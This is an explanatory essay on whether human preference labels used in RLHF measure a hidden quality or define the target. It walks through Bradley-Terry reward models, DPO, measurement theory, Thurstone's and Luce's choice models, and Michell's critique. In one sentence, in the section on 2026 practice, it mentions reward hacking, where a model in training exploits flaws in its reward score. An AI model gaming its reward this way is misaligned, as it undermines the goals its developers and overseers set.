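# What human preference comparisons measure when they are used as alignment targets

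## Preference comparisons in AI training, and what it means to measure something

In a preference comparison, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, collect these judgments and train their models to write the kind of answer people pick. This practice, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want. It uses people's picks as the training target, so by this measure training succeeds when the model's answers would win more comparisons.

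A person's pick between two answers may measure a quality the answers already had, as a thermometer measures the temperature a room already had. The pick may instead define which answer counts as better. Or asking the person to choose may partly create the preference that the pick seems to reveal. Choosing among these views requires some knowledge of what happens to a pick after a person makes it, and of the conditions a procedure must meet before its numbers measure anything.

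### From a pick to a trained model

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different models from the same prompt. One is in neat rhyming couplets, while the other is looser and jokes about a three-second memory. Suppose an annotator, a person paid or asked to compare or rate a model's answers, reads both and picks the first. The record of the prompt, the chosen poem and the rejected poem is a preference label.

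The main reason to collect preference labels is that some tasks, such as writing a poem about a goldfish, have no correct answer. Lambert describes developers using preferences for tasks of this kind. A practical reason is that people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write the better one themselves.

Annotators' rating scales vary. Anthropic's early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no neutral middle, so annotators had to favor one answer. Other interfaces have five points and allow a tie. According to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), HelpSteer3, a public collection of 40,000 answer pairs, has grades from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so slight and strong preferences get the same label.

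Developers then use the preference label, along with others, to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single number called the reward score. They usually start with an existing language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this design typical.

A label contains no number, though, so something has to connect scores to picks. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The model assumes that

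$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is a choice probability, the share of judgments in which annotators pick $y_1$. The formula doesn't specify whether that share is taken over repetitions or over people. The curve $\sigma$ is the link function, which turns a difference between scores into a choice probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The psychologists Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce each developed a theory of choice that leads to a curve of this general shape.

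Fitting means adjusting the reward model so that the picks in the data become as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) gives the loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the labels. This is logistic regression on differences between scores. For the goldfish label, suppose the untrained reward model gives the rhyming poem 0.2 and the loose one 0.5. It then predicts the annotator's actual pick with probability $\sigma(-0.3)$, about 43%, and the loss on this label is 0.85. Training pushes the first score up and the second down. Once the rhyming poem leads by 0.4, the prediction stands at 60% and the loss at 0.51. The push has strength $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$, where the gap is the winner's score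 minus the loser's, so it is strongest on pairs the model gets badly wrong and fades on pairs it already predicts with confidence.

The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to the goldfish prompt would leave the predictions and the loss unchanged, so a reward score of 7 means nothing by itself.

In the last step the reward model stands in for the annotator. The language model writes new poems, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write the objective as

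$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) grows as the two models' answers diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly that divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, training could push the model toward any text the reward model happens to overrate. The reward model learns from a few thousand choices between old answers, then scores new poems that no annotator needs to have seen or compared.

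Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model's probability for an answer is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Turning this around expresses the score through the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}.$$

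The last term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can put this expression straight into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the language model on the labels in a single stage. As Raheja and Pochhi point out, DPO still turns pairwise picks into a score for each answer. Any doubts about the Bradley-Terry assumption therefore apply to DPO too.

### Where developers use the labels in 2026

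Preference labels now play a smaller role in training language models. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, or that a grader can mark against a rubric, as a standard stage of training. A test suite, for example, gives a pass or fail result without anyone having to say which response they prefer. Nvidia's recipe in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) has a main stage of checkable tasks, followed by software engineering and then a separate RLHF stage for instruction following, robustness and the overall quality of interaction.

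*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) offers some evidence for keeping the reward model. Its experiments varied the training prompts and the source of the reward separately. In mathematics and code, neither made much difference. On open-ended requests, gains required a reward model, while training against an automatic checker hit a plateau whatever the prompts. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the experiments relied on AI judges, so they are only indirect evidence of what human readers would think. Still, the results fit the division of labour in Nvidia's recipe.

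The large developers of closed models also report using human preferences. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the crowd workers who help improve its models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) includes human-preference data in the post-training set for the Gemini 3 Pro family. Google also sells the method to customers, who supply records made of a prompt, two responses and a mark for the preferred one. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends the method for preferences that are hard to define with specific labels.

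Some developers collect no new labels but still depend on a model of preferences. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an open reward model trained by others in its RLHF stage, with prompts from HH-RLHF, an older public preference dataset. Its developers also considered HelpSteer3, which has more diverse tasks, but the reward model did not reliably score answers to those prompts.

Reward models are changing too. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) replaces the Bradley-Terry reward model with a generative one, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The stated reason is that such models generalize better and leave less room for reward hacking, in which the model in training exploits flaws in the score. The version in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reads two answers together, describes their strengths and weaknesses, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. It learned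 this from HelpSteer3 and from votes on Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two models. The Bradley-Terry formula is thus optional in current practice. The picks are harder to do without, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* calls the rankings in its data "ground-truth" in the formula used to train its generative reward model.

Evaluation also relies on comparisons. Arena turns its visitors' votes into a leaderboard and sells comparison testing to companies. Lambert notes that the testing business reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within roughly eight months of its launch.

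AI models and checking programs can also make preference comparisons, and the same loss can be used to train on their picks. Whether their picks match human picks is a separate question from whether human picks measure anything.

### Length, hardness and what numbers can represent

Descriptions of this method differ on what it achieves. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents it as inference, in which a latent reward is estimated from noisy human preferences. A latent quantity is an unobserved attribute, such as quality or utility, that is assumed to cause the labels. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also begins from a latent reward and uses the same formula, but it warns that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". A simpler case from outside AI helps explain the difference.

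Lay two rods side by side and see which one sticks out. Lay two rods end to end and compare the row with a third. These are observations, and they contain no numbers. Numbers come in when someone assigns each rod a value $f$ such that

$$a \text{ is longer than } b \iff f(a) > f(b), \qquad f(a \text{ and } b \text{ end to end}) = f(a) + f(b).$$

Arithmetic on the values then corresponds to facts about the rods. For example, if two shelves measure 40 and 50 centimetres, we can tell by addition alone that they will fit end to end along a one-metre wall.

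A harder mineral scratches a softer one, and the Mohs scale records only this order, with numbers from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest. No physical operation on minerals corresponds to adding their hardnesses. The step from 9 to 10 need not equal the step from 1 to 2, and "twice as hard" has no meaning on this scale.

The representational theory of measurement generalizes from such cases. It is the most influential mathematical theory of measurement, according to *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this theory, to measure things is to represent them by assigning them numbers in a way that preserves the observed relations among them. A representation theorem gives conditions on the observed relations under which such an assignment exists. A uniqueness theorem identifies all the other assignments that would preserve those relations equally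 well, and so shows which features of the numbers reflect the things measured and which depend on the choice of assignment.

The simplest pair of theorems concerns only order and matters first for preferences. For answers $a$ and $b$ in a finite set, $a \succsim b$ means "$a$ is at least as good as $b$". The relation is complete if, for any two answers, at least one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if $a \succsim b$ and $b \succsim c$ imply $a \succsim c$.

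*Representation.* If the relation is complete and transitive, there is a function $u$ such that $a \succsim b$ exactly when $u(a) \ge u(b)$.

*Uniqueness.* Another function $v$ represents the same relation exactly when $v$ is a strictly increasing transformation of $u$.

To prove the first part, let $u(a)$ be the number of answers in the set that $a$ is at least as good as, counting itself. If $a \succsim b$, then by transitivity $a$ matches or beats everything that $b$ does, so $u(a) \ge u(b)$. If $a \succsim b$ fails, completeness gives $b \succsim a$. Then $b$'s count includes everything in $a$'s count and also $b$ itself, which $a$'s does not, so $u(b) > u(a)$. Completeness and transitivity are also necessary, because "greater than or equal to" is complete and transitive on numbers. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of numbers can reproduce their preferences.

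Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, builds such a function another way for a ranking without ties. The first item gets any positive fraction, and each later item gets a value above all the earlier ones, below them all, or midway between two neighbouring ones, depending on its place in the ranking. These values differ from the counts above but represent the ranking equally well. For example, three answers ranked A, B, C could have the values 3, 2, 1 or 100, 2, 1. A's lead over B is the same as B's lead over C in the first assignment and far larger in the second, but the ranking gives no reason to prefer either assignment.

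Applying this to real comparisons raises two complications. First, indifference is often not transitive, even for rods. Rod *a* may look equal to *b*, and *b* to *c*, while *a* is visibly longer than *c*. Second, a preference label records only a single choice, so researchers have to construct the relation "at least as good as", for instance by letting $a \succsim b$ mean that annotators pick $a$ at least half the time. Whether that relation is transitive has to be checked in the data.

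### Scale types

In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by which changes to their numbers preserve empirical information. The set of those changes is the scale type.

| Scale type | Permitted change to the numbers | Example | What the numbers convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one substitution | numbers for blood groups | same or different |
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing transformation | Mohs hardness | order |
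| Interval | $x \to ax + b$, with $a > 0$ | temperature in Celsius | order and ratios of differences |
| Ratio | $x \to ax$, with $a > 0$ | length, mass | all of these, and ratios |
| Absolute | none | counts | the number itself |

Stevens added the absolute scale later. The table works as a test, because a statement has empirical content only if it stays true under every permitted change. Sixty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as thirty, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 140 and 86. But the difference between 0 and 30 degrees Celsius equals the difference between 30 and 60 on either scale.

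*Measurement in Science* notes that when people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. The same is true of HelpSteer3's scale from −3 to 3. Averaging such ratings treats them as an interval scale, meaning one with equal steps, and that assumption needs to be justified.

Reward scores are derived from annotators' picks, which seem to provide only ordinal information. Yet the Bradley-Terry formula uses differences between scores, and differences mean nothing on an ordinal scale. The extra information has to come from how often annotators pick one answer over another. The early twentieth-century physicist Norman Campbell held that measurement proper needs either an operation like laying rods end to end or a law that ties the attribute to others that have such an operation, and he rejected the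 measurement of sensations on those grounds. Joining two poems, for example, does not produce a poem whose quality is the sum of theirs. Stevens, by contrast, counted any consistent, non-random assignment of numbers as measurement. The representational theorists took a position in between. In 1964, Luce and John Tukey showed that two attributes can be measured on scales with meaningful differences using only the way they combine to produce an ordered effect, without any end-to-end operation. Preferences are therefore not unmeasurable in principle, but the observations must have the structure that the formula presupposes, because applying the formula cannot create it.

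### Reliability, validity and disagreement

A well-constructed scale can still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists distinguish between reliability, which is how far repeated measurement of the same thing gives the same result, and validity, which is how far a procedure captures the attribute it is said to capture. An annotator who always picks the longer answer would produce perfectly reliable labels that fit a single ranking without exception. Those labels would be a valid measure of length, but they would be a valid measure of quality only to the extent that longer answers are better.

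Test designers often use the Rasch model, in which the probability that a person answers an item correctly is $\sigma(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})$, where $\sigma$ is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. *Measurement in Science* stresses that even when the answers fit this model well, the fit does not determine what the questionnaire measures.

How researchers establish validity depends on what they think it is. According to the psychologist Denny Borsboom, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Many practitioners check validity more indirectly, by seeing whether different procedures intended to measure the same attribute agree.

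Theories of measurement differ over what it means when two instruments disagree, as the history of temperature shows. Thermometer liquids expand at different rates as they warm, so two thermometers that match at freezing and at boiling can differ in between, and two steps of warming that are equal on one can be unequal on the other. The physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there is no fact about which liquid expands evenly until people choose one as the standard. The physicist Percy Bridgman went further and identified each concept with the operations that measure it, so that length measured by ruler and length measured by light signal are strictly two concepts. Realists about measurement reply that scientists speak of error and accuracy and improve their instruments, which would be hard to understand if no true value lay behind the readings.

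It is easy to find two ways of measuring preference that disagree. For example, a reader who sees two poems about a goldfish side by side may pick the rhyming one, but give the looser one a higher mark when scoring each poem alone out of ten on another occasion. If two procedures disagree about which answer is better, must at least one of them be wrong?

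## The view that the labels measure a hidden quantity

If preference labels measure a hidden quantity, each goldfish poem had some level of quality before anyone read it, and the side-by-side pick and the mark out of ten are two attempts to measure that level. If the two methods rank the poems in opposite orders, at least one of them is wrong, just as at least one of two bathroom scales must be wrong if they disagree about which of two suitcases is heavier.

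The realist argument from error applies to annotators too. An annotator who switches her pick after a colleague tells her it contains a false date will probably say that her first pick was wrong. Realists also argue, as *Measurement in Science* reports, that different measuring procedures often give similar results because they are sensitive to the same facts.

But the view implies nothing definite about the labels until someone specifies how a level of quality turns into a pick.

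### Thurstone's fluctuating impressions

*A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) gives an early and still influential account. Thurstone began with the fact that a person who compares the same two specimens of handwriting several times doesn't always pick the same one. He concluded that the impression a specimen makes on the observer varies from one occasion to the next, and that the observer picks whichever specimen makes the larger impression at the time.

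Write $D_a$ for the impression that poem $a$ makes on one occasion. It varies around a typical value $s_a$, which is the poem's place on the scale, with a spread (standard deviation) of $\sigma_a$. Thurstone took the variation to follow the normal, bell-shaped curve. The annotator picks $a$ over $b$ when $D_a - D_b$ is positive. The difference between two such impressions is also normal, with mean $s_a - s_b$ and a spread $\tau$ given by $\tau^2 = \sigma_a^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b + \sigma_b^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two fluctuations. The choice probability is therefore

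$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_a - s_b}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Researchers use the formula in reverse. They observe how often $a$ wins and work out how far apart the two poems must be.

In the general form, even if $\rho$ is the same for every pair, a researcher needs at least five specimens, which give ten observed proportions for nine unknowns. Thurstone described five cases, each with stronger assumptions than the last. In the simplest, Case V, the fluctuations are uncorrelated and all have the same spread, which becomes the unit of the scale. The distance is then $s_a - s_b = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(P)$. If annotators pick the rhyming poem 76% of the time, it leads by one unit, which is the typical size of the fluctuation in a single impression.

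The formula originally applies to one observer who judges every pair many times. To apply it to a group in which each person judges each pair once, Thurstone also had to assume that impressions are normally distributed across people. He thought this assumption was safe unless prejudices for or against some feature of the items being judged split the group.

Thurstone did not straightforwardly believe in a hidden quantity. He called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct", spaced so that the fluctuations are normally distributed. An experimenter can check judgments of lifted weights by putting the cylinders on a balance, but nobody can check judgments of handwriting that way. *Three Psychophysical Laws* therefore treats the proportions as shares of similar judgments rather than correct ones.

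Thurstone did think that experiments could test the construct. Distances calculated from the fluctuations of one specimen should match those calculated from its neighbours. *Psychophysical Analysis* reports that they matched in several of his studies, while a simpler rule for turning frequencies into distances gave values that changed with the specimen used as the base. This match is better evidence for a hidden quantity than the formula itself, because the procedure doesn't force the distances to agree.

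### Luce's route to the Bradley-Terry formula

In 1959 Luce reached almost the same predictions without mentioning impressions at all. His choice axiom restricts only what people choose, as Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, explains. Let $T$ be a set of options and $S$ a smaller set within it. For any option $a$ in $S$, the axiom states that

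$$P_T(a) = P_T(S)\,P_S(a).$$

The chance of choosing $a$ from the large set equals the chance that the choice falls in the small set, times the chance of choosing $a$ when only the small set is available.

Suppose readers choose among three poems and pick the rhyming one 50% of the time, the loose one 30% and a plain one 20%. The choice falls on one of the first two 80% of the time. By the axiom, $0.5 = 0.8 \times P$, so the rhyming poem should beat the loose one in 62.5% of head-to-head comparisons. More generally, let $v(a)$ be the probability of choosing $a$ from the full set. The axiom then gives

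$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{v(a)}{v(a)+v(b)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}} = \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big), \qquad r = \ln v.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula used to train reward models. If the axiom holds, the strengths $v$ are fixed except for a common multiplier, so they form a ratio scale, and differences between the scores $r$ are meaningful.

The axiom has a well-known weakness, which *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls the red bus–blue bus problem. A commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. The city then adds a blue bus, identical except for its color. Under the axiom, the car and the red bus must remain equally likely, so the car's share falls to a third, although most people would expect it to stay at a half. Annotators who see only two answers at a time never face this kind of choice. Pairwise data need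 to satisfy only a weaker condition, the product rule, which *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* credits to Luce and Patrick Suppes (1965).

### Random utility models

Thurstone's and Luce's theories both belong to a larger family, the random utility models. In these models, each option has a fixed utility plus a random term, and the person picks the option with the highest total:

$$U(a) = u(a) + \varepsilon_a .$$

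The models in this family differ in the distribution of the random term. A normal distribution gives Thurstone's model, and a Gumbel (or double exponential) distribution, which is skewed, gives Luce's.

Suppose each answer has an independent, exponentially distributed waiting time with rate $v$, and the answer with the shortest time is chosen. Answer $a$ is then chosen over $b$ with probability $v(a)/(v(a)+v(b))$, which is Luce's formula. Minus the logarithm of $a$'s waiting time equals $r(a)=\log v(a)$ plus a Gumbel random term. The shortest time gives the largest such value, so choosing the answer with the largest value also gives Luce's formula.

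The choice of distribution makes little difference to pairwise predictions. Suppose annotators pick A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time.

| Random term | Link function | Predicted share picking A over C |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (Thurstone, Case V) | normal curve | 85.3% |
| Gumbel (Luce, Bradley-Terry) | logistic curve | 84.5% |
| Exponential | Laplace curve | 82.0% |

It takes a lot of data to tell the first two apart. With a thousand judgments of A against C, the sampling error is about 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between their predictions.

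The exponential version makes the same pairwise predictions as a different theory, which the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969. In his model, each option has a threshold, lower for more preferred options, and the chooser's level of excitation fluctuates. If the level passes only one threshold, the chooser takes that option. If it passes both, the chooser picks at random, and if it passes neither, the chooser waits. Yellott notes that Dawkins's extensive pairwise data fitted all three models very well.

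Yellott also proved that the Gumbel is not the only distribution that yields the Bradley-Terry formula for pairs. Choices among three options would single it out, provided the random terms are independent. If they may be correlated, no choice experiment can identify their distribution. For example, an annotator in a generous mood may think better of both poems, but the shared boost does not affect which one they pick. So even flawless pairwise data would leave the mental process behind the picks largely unknown. Someone who believes in a hidden quantity can accept this, because the claim that the poems have levels of quality does not depend on the exact shape of the noise.

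### What the Bradley-Terry model could get wrong

Ten answers to one prompt form 45 pairs, each with its own choice probability. The Bradley-Terry model predicts these probabilities from the differences between ten scores, one per answer. Because only differences matter, one score can be fixed arbitrarily, which leaves nine free parameters to fit 45 probabilities. If the model fit them all, a hidden quantity would be a natural explanation, because the model could have failed in 36 independent ways.

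One prediction is that preferences have a consistent order. If annotators pick A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they should pick A over C at least half the time too. The model also implies something stronger, that they should pick A over C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates. Fang and colleagues point out that this holds for a broad class of models in which the outcome depends on a difference between scores.

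The Bradley-Terry model also predicts exact numbers. The odds that A beats B are $v(A)/v(B)$. Multiply the odds for A over B, B over C and C over A, and every strength cancels, leaving 1. Rearranged, this is the product rule:

$$P(A \text{ over } B)\,P(B \text{ over } C)\,P(C \text{ over } A) = P(B \text{ over } A)\,P(C \text{ over } B)\,P(A \text{ over } C).$$

If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the rule requires A to beat C 84.5% of the time. If A actually beat C 75% of the time, the ranking would still be A, B, C, but the rule would not hold.

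Finally, an answer's score should not depend on which answers it is compared with. Suppose one team compares the rhyming poem with five clumsy poems and another compares it with five polished ones. If both teams use a common scale, its score should be the same, apart from sampling error. Thurstone's check with neighbouring specimens relies on the same idea.

### Easier judgments and successful predictions

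Comparing seems easier than scoring. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 participants either to give a number for each item or to say which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons so they could mark both groups in the same way.

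Comparing produced fewer errors and took less time than giving numbers in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for comparisons derived from numbers. For the areas of circles, the rates were 6% and 18%. Participants who counted spelling mistakes took a median of 525 seconds, while those who only judged which paragraph had more took 144 seconds.

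The two tasks most like preference labelling had no correct answers, so "error" in those tasks meant disagreement among participants. The rates were 22% and 27% for the relevance of image search results, and 29% and 31% for advertising taglines, the smallest gap of the seven tasks. None of the tasks involved answers written by AI. The experiments are good evidence that comparisons help people recover quantities known to exist, such as distances, but much weaker evidence that a tagline has a hidden quantity of merit.

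Shah and colleagues also suggest that people do not compare two items by scoring each and picking the higher score. This seems to conflict with Thurstone's model, in which the annotator has an impression of each item and picks the larger. But the two may be compatible, because turning an impression into a number could add errors of its own.

The other practical argument is that a reward model fitted to some of the labels predicts the rest better than chance. This could not happen if annotators picked at random, so something in the texts must affect their picks in a stable way. A modest success rate does not count against a hidden quantity, because if annotators pick the better answer in each pair only 70% of the time, even a reward model that always picked the better answer would match only 70% of their picks.

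### Michell's objection

The psychologist Joel Michell has argued for decades that his field assumes, without showing, that the attributes it measures are quantities. He writes about tests of abilities and attitudes, but the Rasch model used for such tests has the same logistic form as the Bradley-Terry model, so his argument also applies to preference comparisons.

*Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (Michell, 2008) centers on the distinction between order and quantity. An attribute's levels can run from less to more without being made up of amounts that add. Length has both order and additive structure, while the Mohs scale of mineral hardness records only order. Michell writes that "Order is half of quantity, and additive structure the other half". He argues that most researchers who build psychological tests take the second half for granted, and he calls this pathological because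 they also fail to list it among their assumptions.

A model's fit to the data does not by itself show that the labels measure a quantity. In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell (2004) points out that if a student's answers depended only on ability, with no random element, a correct answer would show only order, namely that the student's ability was at least equal to the item's difficulty. Everything beyond order comes from the assumed distribution of the errors, which is the part of the model that researchers know least about.

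It follows, paradoxically, that more accurate annotators would provide less information about the distances between scores. If annotators always picked the better of two poems, every choice probability would be 0 or 100%, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores would move apart without limit, and only the ranking would be left. Michell compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through a haze and finds them gone when the haze clears. The astronomer would suspect that the haze had produced them.

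Good fit doesn't remove the suspicion, because quantitative models can fit data that have no quantity behind them. Michell built a set of attitude statements with a purely ordinal structure, and people's responses fitted a standard measurement model almost perfectly. He wants tests of additive structure specifically. For example, ranking students by ability and problems by difficulty doesn't determine whether a strong student is more likely to solve a hard problem than a weak student is to solve an easy one. But if ability and difficulty combine additively, the results of such comparisons must follow certain patterns, which the theory of conjoint measurement describes. Michell would prefer a psychological theory of what makes one level of ability twice another to even these tests.

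### The realist replies

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, accept that nobody tests the quantity assumption by itself, but answer that this is true of every scientific hypothesis. Researchers test the quantity assumption together with assumptions about the shape of the curve, the number of attributes and the wording of the questions, and they regularly reject models that fail.

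Michell was not persuaded. When a model fails, a researcher who is confident of the other assumptions can blame the remaining one, but he found no discussion in six textbooks of the possibility that the attribute was not quantitative. This seems a fair criticism of how researchers have behaved, but it doesn't show that the attributes are merely ordinal. The tests he recommends are also in dispute. According to the blog post *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology*, Guenter Trendler argued in 2019 that conjoint measurement has no practical advantage over older indirect methods, and other measurement theorists published replies.

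The deeper reply is that realists and representational theorists use models for different purposes. On the representational theory, researchers construct a scale from observed relations, so there is no measurement if the relations lack the right structure. Realists propose an attribute to explain the observations, and they hold that it can exist and be measured even when the data are not additive. Borsboom and Mellenbergh give the example of a test item that is harder than another for most people but easier for the most intelligent. Additivity fails, yet both items still provide information about intelligence.

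Thurstone's general formula provides a similar case for preference labels. Suppose poems A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0. Impressions of A and C are fairly steady, with a spread of 1, but B is so odd that impressions of it have a spread of 3. Annotators will pick A over B about 62% of the time, B over C about 62%, and A over C about 92%. Under the product rule, the last figure would be 73%. The rule fails even though each poem has a fixed quality that influences the picks, so evidence against the Bradley-Terry formula is not necessarily evidence against a hidden quantity.

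If realism can survive the failure of any particular formula, its supporters need some other reason to believe in the attribute. Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, argues that realism is built into the use of latent-variable models, since an estimate can be wrong only if there is a true value. He contrasts two kinds of model. In one, the attribute causes the observations, as a dominant personality might lead someone to agree with "I would make a good military leader". In the other, the score summarizes the observations, as socioeconomic status summarizes income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise changes a person's status rather than resulting from it.

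A reward score could be an estimate of a quality that causes people's picks, in which case it can be mistaken, or it could only summarize those picks, in which case there is no further fact for it to get wrong. Borsboom's argument shows what people commit themselves to when they describe reward modelling as estimating a latent reward, but not whether that commitment is correct. He says that a model's good fit does not prove that a latent variable exists. In an experiment he gives as an example, people tossed coins and researchers treated the results as answers to test items. The results fitted the Rasch model perfectly.

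Model-based accounts of measurement offer a less demanding standard. Their supporters distinguish an instrument's reading from the measurement result, which scientists infer by modeling the whole process and correcting for known disturbances, such as the expansion of a metal ruler on a hot day. A preference label would be a reading, and the quality of an answer would be the result. According to *Measurement in Science*, these accounts don't require readings to mirror the structure of the attribute, but they do require results to cohere with background theory and with results from other instruments, settings and models.

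By this standard, Michell's demand for a direct test of additivity is too strict, but the disagreement between the two procedures for ranking the goldfish poems is a serious problem. Researchers would have to find what distorts the results of one procedure or the other, correct for it, and check whether the results agree. If no independently supported correction made them agree, there would be little reason to attribute the score to the poem rather than to how someone asked about it.

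### Why prediction does not settle the matter

If a reward model can predict labels it hasn't seen, that rules out the coin-toss case, since nobody can predict fair coin tosses. But this success rules out less than it seems to, and how much it rules out depends on how developers collect the labels.

Suppose each prompt has two answers and one annotator compares them once. Researchers then observe a single pick, not a choice probability. Without a third answer, the picks can't reveal an inconsistent order or a breach of the product rule. Even if researchers knew the true choice probability $p$ for every pair, the Bradley-Terry model could match all of them by setting each gap between scores to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and Thurstone's formula could match them just as well with different gaps. These comparisons therefore provide none of the 36 ways to fail that ten answers to one prompt would provide.

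The reward model adds a constraint because it computes every score from the text with the same network. But a large network can represent a very wide range of functions, and good predictions show only that the network uses features of the text that correlate with being picked. Those features might be accuracy and clarity, or length and a confident tone.

The usual measure of success, the share of picks predicted correctly, also ignores the distances between reward scores. Cubing every score would leave each predicted pick unchanged, so this measure can support at most a claim about order.

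A model can predict new labels better than chance even if the annotators' preferences have no consistent order. Suppose annotators pick rhyming poems over jokey ones 70% of the time, jokey over plain 70%, and plain over rhyming 60%. These preferences form a cycle, so no ranking fits all three. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison will still rank rhyming first, jokey second and plain third. On new labels it will be right 70% of the time for two of the pairs and 40% for the third, an average of 60%.

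More informative data would include several answers to the same prompt, compared in overlapping pairs, with many judgments of each pair. Such data would test relations that reinforcement learning depends on, because the reward model has to score many new answers to the same prompt on one scale.

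## The view that the labels define the target

A developer who trains a model on preference labels can stipulate that the better of two goldfish poems is the one annotators pick more often, given certain instructions and a certain screen. This is an operational definition, which defines a quantity by the procedure that produces its values. It doesn't require the developer to believe that answers have hidden levels of quality. A reward model can still mispredict what annotators would pick, and a small sample can give the wrong share of picks for each poem. But once the developer knows the true share, there is no further fact under this definition about which poem is better.

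### Bridgman's operations

Bridgman identified each concept with the operations that measure it, an idea he reached partly through his laboratory work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and at those pressures every existing gauge failed. He had to devise new gauges without an established one to check them against. He was also impressed by Einstein's theory of relativity, which showed that physicists had called distant events simultaneous without a procedure for judging whether they were.

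In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Strictly speaking, two procedures for measuring length should therefore have two names. He allowed physicists to keep a single name for practical reasons if the procedures gave the same numbers wherever both could be used, but he doubted that this agreement proved they measured the same thing.

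In 1938 Bridgman admitted that equating meanings with operations, as he had earlier done, was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He now thought that understanding a term requires knowing the conditions under which a speaker would use it, and that measurement is only one such condition. By 1953 he was complaining that he had "created a Frankenstein" and that the word "operationalism" suggested a dogma he had never intended.

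The strict doctrine has two well-known problems. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that if a concept means nothing more than the procedure for measuring it, the procedure is automatically valid. Carl Hempel, another philosopher, objected that science would end up with endless concepts of length and temperature and no unified account of nature. Both problems carry over to preference labels. Every change to the instructions or the screen would create a new sense of "better", and no sense would be more correct than another.

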